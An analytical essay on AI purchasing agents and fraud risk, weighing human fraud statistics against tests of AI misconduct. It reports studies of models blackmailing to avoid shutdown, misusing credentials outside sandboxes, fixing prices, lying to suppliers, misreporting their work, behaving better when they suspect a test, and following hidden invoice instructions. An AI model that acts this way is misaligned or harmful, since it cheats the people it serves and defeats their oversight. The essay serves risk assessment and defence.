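The payer should tell its agents that reviews happen, but decide whether to review each purchase only after it is made and keep that decision secret, so that no agent can plan around it. The reviewer also has to ask about the price, or overbilling like Northline Supply's will pass review.

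## What human fraud rates measure and whether they carry over to AI agents

How many purchases a payer has to review depends on how many are false, which no payer knows in advance for its own AI agents. The best-known percentages on employee fraud, the obvious place to look for an estimate, don't measure how many employees steal.

### What the survey percentages count

Billing schemes made up 21% of the investigated frauds in the ACFE's 2026 survey, but that figure doesn't measure how many employees commit fraud. If only one employee in a company of 1,000 steals, and does so through a billing scheme, billing makes up 100% of the company's fraud cases even though only 0.1% of its employees stole.

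The ACFE survey cannot show how likely an employee is to steal, because it contains neither the number of thieves nor the number of employees. ACFE received 10,276 responses, could use 2,402, and took one case from each usable response. South Africa supplied 123 cases and Japan supplied one. The difference probably reflects where fraud examiners work and who answers surveys, since ACFE warned in its 2016 edition that the regional counts largely follow its own membership.

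ACFE's other well-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, is the median guess of the examiners who took part. The 2016 edition states that it rests on their opinions, not on data about losses. The 2026 edition applies the 5% to world output and gets more than $5.5 trillion.

A narrower survey, ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), produced a median guess of 2.5%. Board and audit committee members guessed 2%, while outsiders such as consultants and regulators guessed 4%. Employees and board members also reported their companies' known losses, which came to just over 1% of revenue in both 2023 and 2024. Even the 1% figure includes cyberfraud and cheating by customers, so it does not measure employee theft.

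### Estimates of how common fraud is

A few researchers have tried to count the frauds that nobody finds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors were suddenly suspicious of all of them. If that scrutiny exposed every fraud already under way at those companies, then

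share of frauds normally caught = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, normal detection would be catching a third of offenders.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and were discovered by the end of 2003. The share of frauds normally caught was between 29% and 52%, depending on the definition of fraud. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this they calculate that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

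The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. That seems reasonable, because the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true total is higher than the estimate.

These are frauds by companies against investors, and the companies settled before a court could rule on intent. One misleading set of accounts is enough for a whole company to count as fraudulent. So the 10% doesn't carry over to cardholders, but about two-thirds of the frauds went unnoticed at large companies with professional auditors, which is sobering.

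*Base-Rate for Employee Theft* (Wimbush and Dalton, 1997) comes closer to measuring what a payer wants to know. It surveyed employees with access to cash, supplies or goods, using two methods that protect people who admit to theft. In the randomised-response method, each person typically flips a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that a particular person has stolen, but if 75% of the group say "yes", about half the group has stolen. In the unmatched-count method, one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list plus one about theft. People report only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated theft rate.

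Both methods put the share who had committed non-trivial theft above 50%, though the figure depends on what counts as non-trivial. Taking stock home is much easier than setting up a fake vendor, so the share who run billing schemes is presumably far lower.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 21% | Investigated frauds that involved a billing scheme |
| 5% | Examiners' guess at revenue lost to all fraud |
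| About 1% | Revenue that US public companies know they lost to all fraud |
| 10% | Large US public companies committing alleged securities fraud in an average year |
| Over 50% | Employees with access to cash or goods who had stolen something non-trivial |

None of these figures is the share of trusted spenders who pay themselves through a vendor in a given year, so a payer who wants that rate for humans has to guess.

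### The argument from employees to agents

Even a good human rate would help only if it applied to software. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. An AI agent with a card has much the same opportunity to steal as an employee with one.
2. It has a similar motive.
3. Similar things hold it back.
4. Spenders with similar opportunities, motives and restraints steal at similar rates.

Two old theories of human crime help in checking the first three. The sociologist Donald Cressey's work on embezzlers became the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a decision about expected gains and penalties.

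*Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) draws on long interviews with about 125 prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. They had rarely needed to learn any special technique. All but one said that anyone in the same job could have done it just as easily. One accountant said he had learned the methods at school, in lessons on detecting embezzlement.

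Opportunity therefore carries over well to AI agents. An agent that can compare vendors, request a card and file an invoice has the skills for a billing scheme, and a model trained on accounting textbooks has probably learned how such schemes work. The main difference is that an agent needs a human to open a merchant account, though it can set up a payment endpoint on its own.

Financial pressure carries over poorly from employees to AI agents. In Cressey's account, the embezzler has a financial problem that he feels unable to tell anyone about. *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) retested the theory and found that such secret problems no longer seemed as important, so this condition may be weak even for people. An agent has no mortgage or gambling debts, and a manager can't check it for ACFE's most common warning signs in 2016, which included living beyond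 one's means, financial difficulties and a recent divorce.

An agent might face other pressures. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) places the pressure with the organisation rather than the AI system. For example, a company puts pressure on its agent by ordering it to cut costs by 20%, whatever it takes. A dishonest user, or an outsider who takes over the agent, can also bring an ordinary human motive.

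Rationalisation is harder to judge. Cressey's prisoners had told themselves, for instance, that they were only borrowing the money. In at least 80% of cases, neither they nor Cressey could say where they had learned the excuse, and they pointed to ideas common in their culture. A language model learns from that culture's writing, so it can produce the excuse, but it is unclear whether it needs one before it acts.

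### What happened when researchers varied the conditions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted the fraud triangle to AI agents and tested ten models. They wrote 35 office scenarios in which an agent did routine tasks and came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond by doing something wrong. They ran each scenario 25 times per model, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both.

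With both an opportunity and a threat, misconduct ranged from 0.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With neither, it ranged from 0% to 1.3%. So these conditions matter for AI agents too, but not quite as they do in the fraud triangle. For GPT-5.4 mini, misconduct occurred in 18.1% of runs with only an opportunity and 14.3% with a threat as well, so a threat wasn't necessary.

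*AI Deception* (2025) offers a different version of the triangle, in which a model deceives only when it has an incentive, a capability and a trigger. Zhang and colleagues' results don't refute this version, because its incentive can be left over from training, and removing a threat from the scenario wouldn't eliminate that incentive.

AI agents can misbehave without writing a justification. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each agent's written reasoning mentioned the threat, the opportunity, the wrongness of exploiting it and a justification for its choice. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, but its reasoning covered all four points in only 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered them in 99.8% and hardly ever misbehaved. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so the reasoning results are weaker evidence than the misconduct rates.

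The scenarios cover sabotage, deception and similar acts, but not stealing with a payment card. An AI judge scored the results and agreed well but not perfectly with a human expert. The rates therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how often agents would pay themselves.

### Whether punishment deters software

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. The expected utility is

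p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf.

Suppose an employee could divert $12,000 in a year with a 10% chance of conviction, and would pay $150,000 to avoid the prison term, the lost career and the shame. The expected result of stealing is $12,000 − (10% × $150,000) = −$3,000, so the employee is better off not stealing. If the chance of conviction fell to 5%, the expected result would be a gain of $4,500.

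People who get caught are often not convicted. In ACFE's 2026 data, employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of known cases ended in conviction.

For an agent that doesn't care about punishment, f is zero and the result is $12,000 whether the chance of detection is 1% or 99%. Audits and reviews would still end the scheme sooner, but the prospect of them wouldn't deter the agent. An agent that values its continued operation might count shutdown as a penalty. The threat of shutdown could backfire, though, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests, threats to an agent's existence or goals tended to produce the most misconduct. The shutdowns in those tests weren't punishments, so this evidence is only suggestive.

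Two other parts of Becker's account do carry over to AI agents. He observes that prisoners can't commit offences while they are in prison, whatever they think of the punishment. A payer gets the same effect by closing an agent's card. He also allows for differences in people's willingness to break the law, and says education may reduce that willingness. For an agent, the counterpart of education is training, which has to prevent most of the fraud that fear of prison prevents among employees.

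| Condition | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The card and the skills of the job | Much the same, but a merchant account needs a human |
| Pressure | Debts, gambling, family trouble | No personal needs; perhaps a threatened goal or a dishonest user |
| Rationalisation | "I'm only borrowing it" | Can produce one but may not need it |
| Punishment | Prison, dismissal, shame | Nothing it clearly cares about, though a payer can stop it |
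| Upbringing or training | Different for each person | The same for every copy of a model |

### For and against using human rates anyway

The strongest reason to apply a human fraud rate to agents is that their behaviour comes partly from human writing, which includes many accounts of people stealing from their employers and justifying it. Agents also work under controls that companies designed to stop human thieves. There is a long, detailed record of what people get past approving officials, vendor lists and receipts, but no comparable record yet for agents. A payer has to assume some rate when it decides how many purchases to review, and people in the business would at least recognise the figure of 1% of spenders.

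However, a common culture doesn't lead to a common rate. The ten models in Zhang and colleagues' tests presumably learned from much of the same text, but the worst misbehaved about 300 times as often as the best in identical scenarios. This is a direct problem for the fourth premise, because all ten faced the same opportunity and threat. Newer models also did better than their predecessors, with GPT-5.5 misbehaving in 4.2% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.5%. A human rate might happen to match one model's rate and be badly wrong for its successor a few months later.

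People and software also behave differently in the same role. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that, as advisers, AI systems warned about fraudulent investments more consistently than lay people did. But the paper also cites earlier work in which AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people would, even when those actions involved harm or deception.

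Human and agent fraud rates are also hard to compare because they may count different things. A human rate is normally the number of thieves per hundred employees, whereas an agent's rate could be per agent, per month or per purchase. If 1,000 agents each make ten purchases a month, a 1% rate per agent means ten dishonest agents, and a 1% rate per purchase means 100 false charges every month. Fraud also requires intent. Zweers and colleagues add technical opacity to the fraud triangle as a fourth condition, because auditors who can't see how a system reached its output can't tell manipulation from a fault. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell which of an agent's bad purchases count as fraud.

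Human data seem most useful for estimating how long a scheme could last and how it would get past the controls. They are a poor guide to how many agents would start one. Even a better estimate of that rate wouldn't solve the problem in the last row of the table above, which is that copies of a model share the same training, while employees have different upbringings.

### One model in a thousand jobs

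Take 1,000 agents that can each spend $1,000 a month, and assume a 1% chance that any given agent diverts its whole allowance.

If the agents are independent, about ten of them will be dishonest and the payer will lose about $10,000 a month. The number of dishonest agents will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. A company could treat a loss like that as a cost of doing business, much as shops do with shoplifting.

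If all the agents run on one model and share its faults, there could instead be a 1% chance that all of them divert their money and a 99% chance that none do. The average monthly loss is still 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000, but in any given month the payer loses either nothing or $1,000,000.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. If N agents can each divert b dollars, each does so with probability q, and the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the standard deviation of the loss (its typical distance from the average) is

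b × √(N × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between agents | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $3,100 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $10,400 |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $31,600 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $99,500 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two agents, but across a thousand it more than triples the spread of their total. The correlation could arise even if the model isn't malicious. If a seller plants text on its website that fools one copy of a model, the same text will probably fool many others.

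Human thieves do cooperate, as the ACFE's figures on collusion show, but it is hard to imagine a thousand employees all turning dishonest in the same month. Because this practically never happens among people, even a perfectly accurate human fraud rate would give the payer only an average and would not reflect the risk of many agents committing fraud at once.

A failure that affects every agent is at least easy to find. If every purchase is false, the payer's first random review will expose the scheme, whereas finding ten dishonest agents among a thousand takes many more reviews. Speed matters because all the agents could spend their full allowance on the first day.

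A payer can also divide the work between models from two developers. If their faults are independent, the chance of losing the whole $1,000,000 falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance of losing $500,000 is about 2%, so the average loss stays the same. The two developers may well have trained on similar text, so the reduction in the risk of losing everything is likely to be smaller. A single prepaid balance behind all the cards, set well below $1,000,000, limits the loss without any assumption about the models.

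### What a clean record allows

A payer might prefer to ignore human rates and rely on its own agents' record. If there have been no incidents in n independent trials, the highest rate p that fits the record at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time.

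| Trials without an incident | Rate the record still allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a payer reviews a random 500 of its agents' 10,000 monthly purchases and finds nothing wrong, up to 0.6% of the purchases could still be false. That is 60 charges, or about $30,000 a month at $499 each. If nobody reviews any purchases, there is no sample from which to estimate the rate. The Virginia cooperative's books would have appeared free of fraud for as long as nobody checked the secretary's charges.

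Random selection makes the 0.6% valid for that month's purchases, no matter how similar the agents are. Using it to predict next month's rate also assumes that the agents will keep behaving the same way. That assumption is less safe when the agents share a model, because a new version from the developer may change all of them at once.

If the question is whether the next version will be honest, each earlier version counts as only one trial, no matter how many purchases it made. Five honest versions would still allow a 45% chance that the sixth will be dishonest. (The figure comes from the full equation because the 3/n shortcut fails for such small numbers.) This view is extreme, since the developer tests each version and usually builds on the one before, but it shows how little a million good purchases by one model establish about another.

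The same caution applies to laboratory results. Three of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet, never misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. Each model had 875 runs, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.34% if the runs were independent. They were 25 repeats of 35 scenarios, however, and repeats of one scenario are far from independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, the limit is about 8%.

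A record also covers only the conditions the agents worked under. A year of honest $50 purchases is good evidence about $50 purchases, but a payer that then raises the limit to $5,000 needs a new record for the higher limit.

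## How AI agents have behaved with money and resources

No published test or incident appears to show an AI agent using an employer's money to pay itself or a vendor or wallet it controlled. The evidence for the argument's fifth premise, that agents will sometimes be inclined to do this, is therefore indirect and comes from agents that mishandled money or broke rules in other ways.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. The rule of three can give an upper limit on how often agents pay themselves, but only with a count of trials in which they could have done so, and hardly anyone seems to have run such trials. Cards made for agents are also new. Mercury launched its version in August 2026. The median human billing scheme lasts 14 months before anyone detects it, so a scheme of that length that began when Mercury's cards launched would still be undetected.

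Suppose a payer finds a $499 charge from Harbor Cloud Tools for software that doesn't exist. The agent may have made a mistake, fallen for an outsider's trick, broken a purchasing rule to help with the job the payer gave it, or wanted the money for its own purposes. There is much more evidence for some of these explanations than for others.

### Mistakes and manipulation

AI agents have made several documented mistakes while running real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run shops, put an agent called Luna in charge of a store in San Francisco. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By September the store had few customers and was losing money, according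 to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs gave another agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, where business went much better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. An auditor who saw only those messages might well have suspected a shell vendor. But there was no account for the agent to control, so this was an error and not self-dealing.

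Outsiders have also persuaded agents to give up money and goods. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A criminal could do the same less openly. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a genuine-looking invoice with hidden text that makes the agent replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. The example is hypothetical, but an agent with no bad intent could make the change simply by reading the invoice and following the hidden instructions.

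News stories about AI-run shops can't show how often agents make strange payments, because journalists pick the shops that go wrong in amusing ways. The stories do show that a strange payment is weak evidence of a dishonest agent. An investigator should find out who controls the payee before trying to work out why the agent made the payment.

*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) covers seven Andon Labs vending machines in the offices of AI companies, where AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. When an agent asks for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs may provide it for a fee, so the company that set up the agents is also one of their suppliers. Andon Labs discloses this, so the arrangement isn't self-dealing, but a payer that copied it would want somebody else to set the fee.

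### Lying and price-fixing in simulated shops

There is much more evidence of agents breaking rules to reach a goal they were given. A good deal of it comes from Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. An agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, and the published score averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

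| Reported | Model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined schemes, then broke 11 truces | Invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Told a supplier falsely that a competitor was cheaper |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices less often than earlier models; 4 of 12 runs in the June comparison | None of the earlier models' deception |
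| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied it |

The Opus 4.6 results come from Futurism, which adds that the cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also reports that Opus 4.6 and two later models lied about paying refunds.

Fable 5 and Opus 5 both recognised the rules they were breaking. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing a price agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and then moved towards similar deals, such as splitting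 products with rivals or setting minimum prices. It also reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, or about $1.42 a run.

The differences between models are less certain than they look in the table, because the tests are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as wide as 9 runs against 4 would still arise by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, though Andon Labs found this didn't explain the whole difference.

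Other developers' models did better on this measure. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in Andon Labs' five Arena runs. In the Opus 5 tests, a GPT model broke two truces and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Dishonesty didn't clearly help, since Fable 5 started every cartel in the five Arena runs but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

In these tests, the agents cheated suppliers, customers and rivals while trying to help the business they worked for. The simulation is about running that business profitably, so an agent has little reason to steal from it. The tests therefore aren't evidence that the same agents would cheat their employer, but an agent that will invent a competitor's quote to get a discount can also produce the false paperwork that a billing scheme needs.

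Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it would do. That would be bad for payers, because a small, regular charge from a plausible software vendor is very hard to detect. A more ordinary explanation is that people often exaggerate rival offers in negotiations, so a model that learned from their writing may treat that as normal business but treat insurance fraud as a crime. In that case, an agent might well refuse to invent a vendor but still pad an order.

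### Misusing access to finish a task

Other tests have given agents access to an employer's systems and recorded whether they stayed within that access. The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep software from affecting anything outside it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier.

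To raise its own card limit, an agent would have to do something close to using credentials it finds. If someone left a Stripe account's secret key in a shared folder, the limit would hold only as long as the agent left the key alone. A payer that tested Mythos 5 in June would have judged it very unreliable at leaving such credentials alone, but that judgment would have been out of date by November.

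In the shop simulation, price-fixing became less common with Opus 4.8, then more common again with Fable 5 a few weeks later. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported at their release that its automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's tests cover many kinds of situation and the shop simulation covers one. A payer should give more weight to a test that resembles the intended job.

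In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low earlier in the year, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that a model's inclinations could change suddenly as models get larger.

In the July test by AISI, the UK institute, an agent invented identities on GitHub. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs (21%) it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate also applies only to this kind of challenge, with the usual cybersecurity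 safeguards switched off.

In a separate case, agents broke out of an OpenAI evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Such incidents appear to be rare, at least in the records that developers can search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The company's contractor had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The scan searched for break-ins, starting with signs of internet access such as web addresses, so it might have missed an agent that spent a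 permitted budget on something for itself. Few of the transcripts would have involved a budget at all.

In all of these cases the agents were trying to finish a task or get a good score, and none seemed to be after money. Such an agent could still put a payer at risk by setting up its own payee to help it do its job. Suppose an agent has a monthly allowance of $1,000 that resets on the first. On 30 April it has $400 left and expects a $1,300 bill in May. It could pay the $400 to its own payment endpoint, keep it there, and put it towards the bill.

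This would be self-dealing under the definition used here, since the agent controls the payee and the payer hasn't agreed. The agent would gain nothing except a finished task. Departments do something similar when they spend what is left of their budget in the last week of the year so as not to lose it. A tight limit otherwise protects the payer, but here it would give the agent more reason to pay itself, as would a category lock that blocked something the job required. There is much more evidence of agents breaking rules to reach an assigned goal than of agents pursuing their own gain, so the first confirmed case of an agent paying itself may well be of this kind.

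### Resources for the agent's own use

There is little evidence that agents take resources for their own purposes. The closest real incident involved an agent that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper about crimes that AI agents might organise, reports that the agent decided on its own to hack a server and mine cryptocurrency. The paper quotes a statement that "these behaviors were not requested by the task prompts".

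Mining turns computing time into money without a merchant account or human partner, so the incident deserves attention. But it is a single case, reported at second hand, and it happened in training, where models show many odd behaviors that their developers later remove. It is also unclear whether the agent had any use for the coins. Human hackers often use the servers they break into for mining, and a model that has read many accounts of such attacks might copy the whole pattern, including the mining. The case would be much stronger evidence if the agent had held the key to the wallet and spent the coins on something it needed.

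The same paper describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent creates a pyramid scheme. Here the agent breaks the law to pursue its user's goal, not its own. From the outside, though, an agent collecting money for its user could look identical for months to one collecting money for itself.

Tests of agents as insider threats come closer to self-interest, but they mostly concern avoiding shutdown rather than money. *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known study, published by Anthropic in 2025, placed 16 models in invented companies with access to company email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the agents few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case in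 real use.

Those models are long out of date. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models differ widely in office scenarios that also combined a threat with an opportunity. Rivasseau's evidence-deletion experiment is barely relevant here because the agents were following a boss's orders.

The insider tests give the fifth premise some support, because blackmailing somebody to avoid a shutdown and diverting money to pay for one's own continued running would serve the same purpose. The support is weaker than the rates in those tests suggest. An agent in one of these scenarios reads a few emails and acts within minutes, while an agent running a billing scheme would have to keep up a false vendor for months, across many separate tasks and often without continuous memory. Luna couldn't keep track of a policy it had written. Better memory would remove this obstacle, and developers are working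 hard on that for good reasons.

### Whether the tests exaggerate or understate

A skeptic can point out that nearly all the alarming rates come from situations that researchers designed to produce them. The sandbox was deliberately weak, the blackmail scenario gave the agent a motive, a victim and a deadline, and the shop simulations had agents compete directly on profit and deal with difficult suppliers. An ordinary purchasing agent that orders toner every month will probably never face anything like this, so its rate of misconduct should be far lower.

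Thinking that nothing is real can also make an agent behave worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, the same model might treat real customers properly, but only if it correctly judged that they were real. An agent with a real card that mistook its job for a test could treat the payer's $1,000 as if it were not real money. Similarly, Anthropic's models got into real systems after being told that everything around them was simulated.

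The opposite worry is that models recognise tests and behave better in them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a coding task that offered an obvious way to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

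That post also reports that Fable 5.2 appeared almost perfectly honest on most of the benchmark, and the author at first assumed that the few cases marked as cheating were grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A purchasing agent that did this would file an invoice that differed slightly from the order, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on an agent's own records.

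Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's own tests, too, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. An investigator who examined the model's internal activity during Anthropic's audits found that in 43% of transcripts it internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

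Suspicion of being tested could explain part of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. If the model suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, all the misconduct would come from the other 57%, where the rate would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. If suspicion instead lowered the sandbox rate as much as the extra line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating, by a factor of almost five, the true rate would be about 15%. Both calculations apply a number from one test to another, so neither is an estimate. But even 15% is less than half of Mythos 5's rate, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

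Payers can partly avoid the problem of agents recognizing tests by reviewing real purchases. An agent that buys office supplies every day has few clues that any particular order is a test, and none if a reviewer picks orders after they are placed. Such a review can show how agents behave with existing payees, but not what they would do if they controlled a payee themselves.

A developer could easily test this directly by giving an agent an ordinary purchasing job in a simulated company, a card with a monthly limit, and the ability to create a payment endpoint. In some runs the agent would also have a reason to want money, such as a bill for its own computing time or a task that its budget can't cover. The developer would then count how often the agent paid the endpoint. If 300 different scenarios produced no payments, the rate in similar situations would probably be below 1%. Runs without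 a reason to want money would show whether agents ever do this unprompted, and runs with the underfunded task would show whether they do it to get their work done.
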